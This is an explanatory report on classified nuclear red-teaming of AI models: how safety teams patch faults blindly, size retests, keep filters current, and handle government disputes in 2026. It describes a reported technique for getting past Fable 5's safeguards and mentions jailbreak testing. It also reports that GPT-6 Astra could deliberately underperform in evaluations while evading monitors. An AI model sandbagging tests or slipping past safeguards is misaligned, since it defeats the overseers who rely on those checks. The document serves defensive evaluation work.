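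Naming the topic removes the dilemma, but it may reveal what the government considers sensitive. Naming a category of five topics looks like a reasonable compromise. It reveals 2 bits of information instead of 4.3, but the resulting fix blocks 4,000 more harmless conversations a day.

NNSA might reveal the faulty topic even if it tried not to. If it retested after every change and reported only whether any failures remained, the engineers could halve the list of topics with each test and identify the faulty one in at most five.

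Instead of blocking whole topics, the team could filter requests in all 20. A filter that stops 90% of dangerous requests and wrongly stops 10% of harmless ones would block 2,000 harmless conversations a day and cut the failure rate in the weak topic from 80% to 8%. That is much better than blocking five topics at random, and no one has to tell the team which topic is weak. But the failure rate would fall that far only if the filter worked as well in the weak topic as in the others, which is doubtful if that topic's connection to weapons is secret.

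### How a blind patch goes wrong

A patch that is too broad is the easiest kind to notice, because users complain and the model or its filter refuses harmless test questions. The team can write these questions without classified information. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a set of AI safety tests, uses an AI model to write short, natural questions that are harmless but contain sensitive terms. Its instructions rule out explanations such as "for my thesis", because real users rarely justify themselves. A nuclear version might include the question "How do a reactor's control rods work?"

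Because the engineers base both the fix and their test prompts on the same guess about the fault, a patch that is too narrow may go undetected until a retest or until someone exploits the gap.

Some patches respond to wording instead of substance, so they block a history student who mentions a bomb and let through a dangerous question that avoids the word. Matching on words is imprecise. When O'Brien and colleagues filtered documents for a later stage of training, their list of terms alone removed 9.36% of them. After a classifier read the flagged documents and put back the ones it judged acceptable, the share fell to 4.96%, so nearly half of what the list had caught was probably harmless. Engineers can check a patch for this fault by rewriting a blocked prompt in plainer language with the same meaning. If the model then answers, the patch was responding to the wording.

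A later update can also undo a patch that worked. O'Brien and colleagues tested a protection called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. When they trained the protected models further on Wikipedia text unrelated to the dangerous subject, the protection quickly stopped working. The models with filtered training data were unaffected. These were fairly small models, and a company's routine updates may do less damage, but the fault could return without anyone attacking the model. The team should therefore keep its old test prompts, rerun them after each update, and look for any that the old version refused and the new one answers. This won't detect the return of a fault that those prompts never triggered.

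### The access restrictions in the Opus 4.6 system card

Public statements about missing information come from outside nuclear work. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its Opus 4.5 remark that "information access restrictions" partly explained its limited understanding of weapons threats, including how a model's abilities translate into real danger.

The remark comes from a passage on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but Anthropic's evidence there came from biology tasks and a biology trial in which experts got slightly less help from the new model than from the old one. Anthropic concluded that the new model was below the danger threshold, though again less clearly than it would have liked, and promised more work on threat models, tests and safeguards.

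Anthropic didn't say who was restricting the information. It could have been governments keeping secrets about foreign weapons programmes, or biologists who didn't want to write down dangerous methods. Either way, the company would have trouble choosing a fix, because it couldn't be sure which of the model's abilities were worth removing.

### The June 2026 order

Four months later the government issued its order on foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to take its newest models offline. Public accounts describe a cybersecurity problem, and nothing public shows that the case was nuclear.

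On 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control directive that applied even to its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". The company had received only verbal evidence of a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards, which was to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It had also reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

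Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available. The shutdown was therefore a way to obey the order, not strictly a blind patch.

The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Sy and Hudgins reported for PBS on 16 June that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Amrith Ramkumar of *The Wall Street Journal* told PBS that few specifics were public and that many cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic later said that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities.

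Anthropic then reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the reported behaviour. Anthropic says the classifier stops the specific technique in over 99% of cases. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users get a notice, and Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead.

Access returned in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to Steptoe, another law firm, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security flaws in its own models, coordinate future launches with the government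 and report malicious use.

Anthropic could build a targeted fix because it could read the Amazon report and run the technique itself. After a nuclear finding, the equivalent report would be a classified transcript. The safety team could still turn the model off or widen its filters, but couldn't build a classifier for behaviour that nobody was allowed to describe to them.

A scoring scheme proposed after the dispute might help with part of this. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a common way to score techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The four scores cover how far a technique takes a user beyond existing tools, how many different harmful tasks it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The scheme is for cybersecurity, but NNSA could score a nuclear finding in much the same way without naming its subject. High scores on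 the first two measures would justify blocking a great deal at once. If the second score were low, the team would know to look for one narrow fault, but not where to look.

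## Checking that the fix worked

After changing a model or its filters, the safety team needs to know whether users can still get the dangerous help. Only a classified retest can check this directly. In the meantime, the team can run its own prompts, test the model's nuclear knowledge with unclassified questions, and monitor how the fix works with real users.

| Check | Who can run it | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
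| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic prompts | Safety team | The fix handles the cases the team thought of | Whether those cases resemble the finding |
| Unclassified knowledge test | Safety team or an outside nuclear expert | How much general nuclear knowledge the model has | Whether refusals and filters work, and anything that depends on classified facts |
| Live monitoring | Safety team | How often the fix gets in the way of harmless users | Dangerous conversations that nobody noticed |
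| Classified retest | People allowed to see the questions and answers | Whether the original fault remains | A small leftover failure rate, and any difference between the tested copy and the public product |

Nobody appears to have published the results of a nuclear retest on a repaired model. Some figures for the other checks are public, and nearly all of them come from developers testing their own products.

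### The 2025 classifier test

In testing, Anthropic's nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. But only 80 to 85 of the prompts were harmless, going by the published percentages and FedScoop's count of just over 300 prompts in total.

About 85 harmless prompts is a small sample for a claim of zero false positives. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.5% of harmless prompts would still wrongly flag none of 85 about 5% of the time (0.965⁸⁵ ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only false-positive rates above about 3.5%, or nearly 4% if there were 80 harmless prompts.

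The exact rate matters a lot in live use, where nearly all nuclear conversations are harmless. Suppose Claude has 100,000 nuclear conversations and 100 of them are concerning. The classifier would catch about 95 of those, and the number of false flags would depend on its true false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
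| 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 3.5% | 95 | 3,497 | 3% |

Anthropic's result is compatible with every row. To find the same 95 conversations that deserve their attention, reviewers would read about 200 under the first row and nearly 3,600 under the last.

To show that the false-flag rate is below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to run about 3,000 harmless prompts without a single false flag. Writing them takes no secret knowledge, and NNSA would reveal little by confirming that a question about reactor maintenance is harmless. Adding these prompts is probably the easiest way to improve the test.

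The detection figure is more precise because it is based on more prompts. If the classifier missed 12 of 230, its true miss rate on prompts like these is between about 3% and 9%.

The bigger limitation is that Anthropic based the prompts on NNSA's examples. The test therefore measures how well the classifier agrees with the shareable list, not how much of the original finding the list covers. If a finding concerned a subject too sensitive for the list, no prompt would mention that subject, and the classifier could score 100% while missing it every time.

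Anthropic also doesn't say whether the published figures came from new prompts, which would be better evidence, or from prompts that had already guided an adjustment. OpenAI dealt with a similar problem when it tested a recent model against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half the prompts in each fixed jailbreak test came from a "held-out" attacker, an AI system whose prompts OpenAI had not used in training.

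A nuclear safety team could do the same by having one group write the training prompts and another group, which hasn't seen them, write the test. This would expose a filter that had learned only one group's phrasing. It wouldn't reveal a subject missing from the list, because both groups would have read the same list.

### Nuclear tests without classified material

A developer can also test what its model knows about nuclear subjects in general. The latest OpenAI system card with such a test appears to be OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025. It has two sets of multiple-choice questions, both by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT:

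- 222 questions on nuclear engineering, with a focus on subjects relevant to preventing the spread of weapons. The best model, OpenAI's deep research, scored 77%.
- 87 harder questions that require expert or hands-on knowledge, connections between fields, or extra calculation. Deep research again did best, with 74%.

OpenAI says it "did not use or access any U.S. classified information or restricted data" in this test, and that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in developing a weapon. It concluded that GPT-4.5 couldn't meaningfully help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon, but noted that this conclusion was limited by what it could test and that a comprehensive assessment would require working with the Department of Energy. OpenAI also points out that someone who gets help from a model still needs nuclear material and large, expensive facilities, which are hard to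 obtain and hide.

Later OpenAI cards emphasize dangers other than nuclear ones. The *ChatGPT agent* card (July 2025) reports biological, chemical and cybersecurity tests. In the introduction to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. A newer nuclear test may exist, since OpenAI often publishes cards and addenda; its *Deployment safety* page lists an entry dated 29 October 2026.

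Rerunning a test like Hecla's may show a safety team whether its repair worked, depending on the repair. If the developer removed weapons material from the training data and trained a new model, the score on weapons questions should fall while the score on reactor physics stays about the same. A drop in both would mean the developer had removed too much.

If the developer trained the model to refuse, the test might show no change. In OpenAI's biology tests of GPT-4.5, for example, the model scored up to 59% on long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat before safety training and other protections. Afterwards it scored 0% on every stage because it refused to answer. But on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, it scored 83% before and 85% after. The model still had the knowledge, and the protections didn't stop it from picking the right option from a list. A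 team that trained a model to refuse nuclear questions and then reran a multiple-choice test could easily conclude that the training had failed.

Modest changes are also hard to detect with a small test. OpenAI reports a 9% improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 on the 87 questions and calls it significant, but a score of 74% on a test that size has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that margin suggests because both models answered the same questions. Still, a repair that lowered a model's score by four or five points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

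### What live traffic can show

Monitoring shows the team how a fix handles wording that no engineer invented. This is how Anthropic learned that its classifier flagged harmless conversations about the news. Anthropic also says real-world performance "has confirmed that the classifier works effectively beyond our testing environment", but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't check the claim.

False alarms are easy to find because a person or another AI system reviews each flagged conversation, but finding a miss requires searching the unflagged ones. In the invented example above, the classifier misses about five concerning conversations out of 100,000. A reviewer who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any of the five, and might not recognize one without knowing what the specialists were worried about. The company would also be reading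 many innocent people's conversations.

A quiet period after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. Suppose people try to exploit a certain fault once a year on average. Even if the repair did nothing, there would be a 61% chance of six months passing without an attempt.

A better way to look for misses is to plant concerning conversations in live traffic and count how many the filter flags. Anthropic's red teamers did something like this by accident. Planted conversations can reveal failures that a laboratory test wouldn't, such as a filter switched off for one product or alerts that nobody reads. But they have the same blind spot as other synthetic prompts.

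Real conversations can also improve the next test. OpenAI builds its Production Benchmarks from real conversations in which its existing models weren't yet giving ideal responses. A nuclear team could similarly add wrongly flagged news discussions, with personal details removed, to the test's harmless examples. Dangerous conversations would be harder to collect, because uncleared staff would recognize only the obvious ones.

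### How many questions a retest needs

Suppose NNSA agrees to repeat the classified test, and the fix has cut the failure rate in the weak topic from 80% to 10%. If the specialists ask ten questions, the model has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of answering all ten safely, even though it still gives dangerous help on one request in ten.

More questions help, but it takes a lot of them to rule out a low failure rate. This table gives the chance that a faulty model passes every question:

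| Failure rate after the fix | 10 questions | 30 questions | 100 questions | 300 questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% | effectively 0 |
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | effectively 0 |
| 1% | 90% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%, the specialists need 299 safe answers in a row, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. If one of the answers is dangerous, they need about 470 questions in total to support the same claim.

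The hypothetical NNSA test had ten questions per topic, which was enough to find a fault that appeared 80% of the time but is far too few to confirm that the fix worked. Even if all ten answers are safe after the fix, the failure rate in that topic could still be as high as 26%.

A 1% failure rate matters more when a user asks repeatedly than when they ask once. If someone who wants weapons help has a 1% chance of getting it on each attempt, they have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its jailbreak tests. It gives an automated attacker a set number of attempts and counts the model as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help on every one. NNSA could report its retest in the same way, as the chance that the model gives no unsafe help in 10 or 100 attempts.

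The 300 trials also have to be reasonably independent. Good classified questions are hard to write, so specialists might ask 30 questions ten times each. If the model gives much the same answer every time, the repeats add almost no information, and 30 questions without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 10%. Rewording the question each time would help, and would also catch a patch that responds only to certain words.

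Cleared specialists have to judge the answers, and at ten minutes each, 300 answers would take 50 hours. A good fix shortens this by producing more refusals, which take seconds each to mark.

Repeating only the questions that the old model failed could save NNSA effort, but it can make a useless repair look successful. Suppose that in the scattered version of the invented test, where the model failed 8 of 200 questions, it has the same 4% chance of failing any question on any attempt. If the specialists ask the eight failed questions again, an unchanged model will pass all of them 72% of the time (0.96⁸), because it failed those particular questions only by chance.

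The specialists can guard against this by testing the old and new models together, without knowing which is which. If both pass, the retest can't show whether the fix worked. If the old model fails often and the new one doesn't, the fix probably had an effect. The developer would need to keep a copy of the old model, which is easy, and NNSA would have to mark twice as many answers.

### Why a reused test gets weaker

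Suppose the safety team submits five different fixes, and each leaves a 10% failure rate. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one fix passes a ten-question retest is 88%, up from 35% for a single fix. The team will naturally keep the one that passed, so even if nobody cheats, the result is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. A longer test reduces this problem. With 300 questions and a 1% failure rate, five submissions raise the chance of at least one pass from 5% to 22%.

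NNSA could prevent this by writing 600 questions, using half during repairs, and keeping the other half for one final retest. That doubles the work of writing questions, but the final result would be valid. The old questions would still be useful for checking that the fault hasn't returned in a later model. OpenAI does this kind of "regression testing" to see whether new models resist jailbreaks found in earlier rounds.

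A test can also become too easy. OpenAI has dropped two of its older tests of prompt injection, attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, because recent models do so well on them. If every model passes NNSA's test, the agency can't tell whether a fix helped, and it may need new questions like those a clever user would ask now.

Some models can also behave differently in a test, a newer problem that fresh questions don't solve. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found this mostly by instructing the model to do so, and it says Astra is better overall than its predecessor at respecting safety limits. But it cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings. A classified session made up entirely of weapons questions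 probably looks quite unlike ordinary use, so NNSA could mix in routine engineering work to make it less conspicuous.

### Testing the same product that the public uses

The last section's hypothetical filter stopped 90% of dangerous requests. If the safety team repairs the weak topic with this filter and leaves the model alone, the retest result depends heavily on what NNSA is testing:

| What NNSA tests | Failure rate in the weak topic |
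| --- | --- |
| The model without the filter | 80% |
| The model with the filter on every conversation | 8% |
| The public product, if the filter checks one conversation in ten | 73% |

Retesting the first version would suggest that the repair had failed completely. Retesting the second would make the public product look much safer than it is. The retested copy therefore needs the same filters as the product, with the same settings and coverage.

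The test also has to account for what the filter does when it flags something. If it only alerts staff, as Anthropic's nuclear classifier appears to do, the user still gets the answer, and all three failure rates would be 80%. The specialists would then have to record whether the filter flagged each dangerous answer. If blocked questions go to an older model, as Anthropic arranged for Claude Fable 5, the test environment needs that older model too, because it might give a dangerous answer.

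Some protections are hard to reproduce in a classified system. OpenAI's safety context, for example, combines warning signs from several of a user's conversations. A specialist in a secure room has no such history, so NNSA would have to invent users with plausible past conversations.

Testing the model without its filters is still useful, because it would show NNSA what a user who got past them could obtain. OpenAI runs its main jailbreak tests this way and says that they measure only one layer of protection. Ideally, NNSA should run the retest with and without the filters and report both results. The developer could also record a digital fingerprint of the model and filter files, so that the testers can confirm they have the current version. Whenever it changed the model or the filters, it would have to send new copies and perhaps wait for another retest.

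### Who checks the government's judgment

Because the company can't see the grounds for NNSA's verdict, any check on the specialists' judgment has to come from someone else with access.

The most developed public argument about this problem concerns cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, requires classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities, but not for their nuclear knowledge. The official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs several agencies to develop the tests and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered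 model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objects to this arrangement because the NSA director has authority both to set the standard and to decide which models meet it, with no outside experts in a position to catch errors. The order is a little less clear-cut, since several agencies develop the benchmarks together and the director's "determination" could mean the threshold, the decision on each model, or both. But the criticism seems right on any of these readings, because the officials whom the director must consult all belong to the executive branch and the order gives none of them a veto.

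NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. The article also cites a *New York Times* report that NSA was trying out Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in foreign networks. An agency in this position might play down a danger to keep a useful model available, or exaggerate it to get early access. NNSA has a milder conflict of interest, since it uses AI in its own work. Defense One noted that Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the pre-release programme was fully running, so there may be no decisions to criticize yet.

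Secrecy makes errors harder to find. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that developers without clearances may not learn how their own models scored. She adds that the executive order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to GAO, Congress's audit office. She acknowledges that some of the secrecy is justified, because a public benchmark would help adversaries work out which attacks the government can detect.

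Liu proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres, which work for the government under long-term agreements, as third-party assessors. Her examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. The centres have experience in AI and cybersecurity, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

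She admits that an extra assessor would take time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. The time could still be a problem. If the assessor needed one week of the 30 days, a developer that took a week for each round of testing and repair would have time for three rounds instead of four. The funding is also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relies on existing appropriations and doesn't make clear what resources are available for developing the benchmarks.

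The centres are also less independent of the government than of the developers. Liu counts their working relationships with the agencies that build the benchmarks as an advantage, and they do help with speed. But a centre that depends on an agency for contracts may hesitate to tell that agency it is wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' main worry seems to be influence from developers. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), it objects that AI safety claims rely entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they have chosen. That overlooks NNSA's nuclear tests, though outsiders can't see those results.

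Assessors in a nuclear retest would need access to Restricted Data, which a Defense Department clearance doesn't provide. Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia have the right expertise and are federally funded research centres themselves, but NNSA sponsors them, and some may have helped with the original test. The best candidate might be a weapons laboratory that had no part in that test. There is precedent for this, since Los Alamos and Livermore already review each other's weapons work.

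Such an assessor wouldn't have to repeat the whole test. It could mark the same answers as NNSA's specialists without seeing their marks. In a hypothetical case, NNSA marks 12 of 300 answers as dangerous and the assessor marks 11, but only four answers are on both lists. The two agree on 285 answers, but 281 of those are answers both considered harmless. They disagree on 15 of the 19 that at least one of them marked as dangerous. With a reviewer's approval, the assessor could give the developer these counts without describing any of the answers, and the developer would have solid grounds for asking NNSA to look again.

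## Keeping the exchange working over new models, other companies and political disputes

A passed retest covers one version of one model, and developers replace their models quickly. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, then published system cards for Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. These dates are 28 days apart on average.

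Nobody appears to have published how long a nuclear test of an AI model takes, from the first question to the retest. The first red teaming lasted a year, though it covered more than one model, and Anthropic and NNSA then took roughly four months to get a classifier running. If a full cycle took 90 days and Anthropic released a model every 28 days, NNSA would have about three models in progress at once (90 ÷ 28 ≈ 3.2), and three newer models would be out by the time the safety team had repaired the first.

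NNSA kept testing after the first year. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a digest of a WIRED article, quotes Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, as saying that NNSA had been red teaming successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and giving the company feedback. She didn't say whether NNSA tested every model or how soon it gave feedback.

A new model may need a nuclear test even if it is no more capable than earlier ones. Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5, and that Sonnet 5 doesn't advance the frontier set by its larger models. That is a fair reason to expect no new dangerous knowledge, but a nuclear failure also depends on whether the model refuses, and refusals don't reliably improve with each release. A smaller model with weaker refusals could answer a question that a larger one refuses.

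NNSA could handle most releases with a short standard test. Suppose NNSA asks each new model 300 classified questions, some of them new each time, and the model refuses 270. At ten minutes each, the other 30 answers would take five hours to mark.

NNSA could also help by numbering its findings. A specialist could then tell the safety team "finding 7 is back", and the engineers would know which old repair to strengthen without learning anything more about the subject. The message reveals that two models share a fault, so a classification reviewer would need to consider it alongside earlier summaries.

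### Why indicators and filters age

The basic science of nuclear weapons is about 80 years old, so NNSA's list of risk indicators shouldn't go out of date as fast as a list of malicious software. But the way people use the models changes. A list from 2025 might describe a user who keeps asking for more detail than any course would need, but a user in 2026 can give the model a folder of files and ask it to finish the calculations, and there may be no suspicious question to flag.

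Better models also give a filter fewer chances to catch someone seeking weapons help. Suppose the filter has a 30% chance of flagging any one of that person's messages. If an older model needs ten messages of explanation before it can help, the filter has a 97% chance of flagging at least one (1 − 0.7¹⁰), assuming the chances are independent. If a newer model can understand the request from one message, the chance is 30%.

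A filter that reads a model's answers may miss more dangerous ones when the model is replaced, because engineers set the filter's threshold using the old model's writing. Suppose the filter gives each answer a danger score, the scores of dangerous answers follow a bell curve, and the threshold catches 95% of the old model's dangerous answers. If the new model writes more tersely and its dangerous answers score one standard deviation lower, the same threshold catches only 74%.

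The engineers can't easily measure this drop, since they aren't allowed to see the new model's worst nuclear answers. But they can compare how the filter scores the two models on harmless technical questions. If the new model's answers consistently score lower, the engineers should probably lower the threshold.

Harmless examples need updating too. The 2025 classifier wrongly flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East, and the next crisis may be somewhere else. Anthropic can write new ones itself, but only NNSA can revise the indicators. There is no public sign that it has done so since 2025.

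### The 2026 dispute

The exchange works only if the government and the developer are still talking. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk. Reports differ on how long agencies had to comply. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that most had to stop at once and only the Pentagon got six months. The Spokesman-Review's *Trump directs U.S. agencies to toss Anthropic's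 AI* reported that other agencies using the products also got six months.

NNSA is part of the Energy Department, so the president's order applied to it, but the Pentagon's label didn't directly apply. Salem (2026) obtained what seems to be the only public statement on the matter, reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. An NNSA spokesperson said on or before 6 March that the department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", as the president had directed. The spokesperson didn't mention red teaming or the classifier. Anthropic's public statements at the time defended its two limits and promised a court challenge, but don't seem to have addressed the NNSA work.

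Testing a model doesn't obviously count as using it. NNSA's specialists have to run Claude on government systems to test it, which looks like use, but they do so to find out whether it endangers the country. An order meant to remove a supplier from government doesn't need to stop that. The department hasn't published the outcome of its review.

Hegseth's first announcement could have disrupted the work indirectly. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Read literally, this ban would have covered Amazon, whose cloud helped bring Claude into classified settings, and Honeywell, whose subsidiary runs Sandia National Laboratories. The formal notice was narrower. According to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only customers'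 use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts. Microsoft's lawyers also concluded the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

| Law | Court | Result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Title 10, section 3252 | Federal district court in California | Anthropic won, 27 August | The designation was retaliation for the company's public criticism |
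| Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | The Pentagon won 2–1, 25 September | The law doesn't require a bad motive, and the Pentagon's worry was reasonable |

In California, Judge Rita Lin had already issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that she later found for Anthropic on four of five claims. She also found that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could have cleared up if given the chance.

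The Washington ruling leaves the other designation in force, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep treating it as binding. The designation covers Defense Department work, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that it doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the government as a whole. So the designation gives NNSA no legal reason to stop testing.

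Anthropic has asked all of the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged them to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing, because the full court has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

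Part of the appeals court's reasoning could affect nuclear safeguards. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government's evidence included Claude refusing to answer researchers' questions at one agency, but names neither the agency nor the subject. The majority also pointed to Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, and a fix for a nuclear finding is such a restriction. A developer could therefore train a model to refuse weapons questions because NNSA found a fault, and then see another department cite those refusals as a reason not to buy it. Giving government users a separate version could avoid some of this, but NNSA would then have two versions to test.

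### Did nuclear testing continue?

NNSA's testing probably changed in March, while the Energy Department was reviewing every use of Claude. There is little evidence about the testing after that. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the White House led a thaw after the Pentagon dispute, which would have made it easier to resume testing. Relations worsened again in June, when the government's order on foreign nationals took Anthropic's newest models offline.

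Anthropic's system cards don't show whether NNSA's testing was suspended. The Opus 4.6 card, which describes the testing, came out shortly before the president's order, and the September card, which has no nuclear heading, came out about six months after it. That timing fits a suspension, but the change of thresholds could explain the missing heading equally well.

If testing stopped, the classifier could keep running, because Anthropic already had the list and the example prompts. But NNSA would no longer check labels or revise indicators, and nobody could run a classified retest of a new model. The company's cleared employees might also lose their access in a dispute. The classifier would slowly fall out of date, but users and most staff might not notice because it would still be producing flags.

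### Have other companies adopted the method?

Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer would have a blueprint for working with NNSA, according to its *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*. More than a year later, there appears to be no public evidence that another developer has built a filter from NNSA's indicators. The table lists the closest publicly known connection for each of the main US companies.

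| Company | Closest public connection |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Cleared researchers advising on the national laboratories' use of its models; its own unclassified nuclear tests |
| Google | A 2026 agreement with CAISI that supports classified testing |
| xAI | The same kind of agreement with CAISI |
| Meta | Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, which has a nuclear workstream |

None of these amounts to adoption. OpenAI's arrangement, for instance, mainly gives scientists a tool. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that about 15,000 scientists would get access.

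A company might have adopted the method quietly, since announcing a filter invites people to probe it. Slow progress also has practical causes. Anthropic can describe its procedure to a competitor, but the list came from NNSA, and Anthropic may need permission to pass it on. Each new company would also want NNSA to check its labels, which takes specialists' time. A threshold that suits Claude's conversations may not suit another company's product.

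The harmless test prompts would be the easiest part to share, and the Frontier Model Forum could maintain one set for all its members.

### Why the method doesn't protect open-weight models

Messages to Claude go to servers that Anthropic or a cloud partner controls, where a classifier can scan the conversation. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. When someone runs a downloaded model on their own computer, the developer never receives the conversation and so can't flag it, and the user has no account to suspend.

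The developer could publish a filter alongside the weights, but the user can choose not to run it. Publishing it would also expose the indicators to anyone willing to probe the filter. The effects of refusal training are included in the weights, but a user can weaken them by training the model further.

The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that filtering the training data holds up better against further training, but filtering done in response to a finding can only help the next model.

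Classified tests of open-weight models have to come before release to be of much use to the developer. If NNSA finds a fault in a hosted model after release, the company can change the model for everyone that day. With an open-weight model, people may already have thousands of copies, which no one can recall.

One advantage of open weights is that NNSA doesn't need the developer's cooperation. It can download a model from a company in any country and test it in a secure system. It could then give its risk indicators to the cloud companies that host the model for customers. That would cover people who use the model through a website, probably including most amateurs, since the largest models need expensive hardware. It would not cover a state weapons programme, which can afford the hardware to run the model itself.

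How much this undermines Claude's filter depends on how good the best unfiltered model is. If an open-weight model can give the same help, someone blocked by Claude's filter can switch to it, so the filter mainly gives Anthropic's staff a chance to notice the attempt. If open-weight models are a year behind, the filter delays access to the strongest help by about a year.

### Voluntary cooperation or a standing duty

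Anthropic's nuclear work with NNSA is voluntary, and so is the pre-release access under the 2026 executive order on cyber capabilities. The alternative is a law that requires developers to submit certain models for testing and the government to report back.

Voluntary cooperation has advantages. A developer that chooses to take part can share a model early and provide versions without safeguards, and the two sides can change their methods at any time. Anthropic and NNSA developed their exchange of synthetic prompts as they went along, and a statute drafted in 2023 would probably not have provided for it. NNSA may also speak more freely to a partner than to a company whose lawyers are looking for grounds to contest a failed test.

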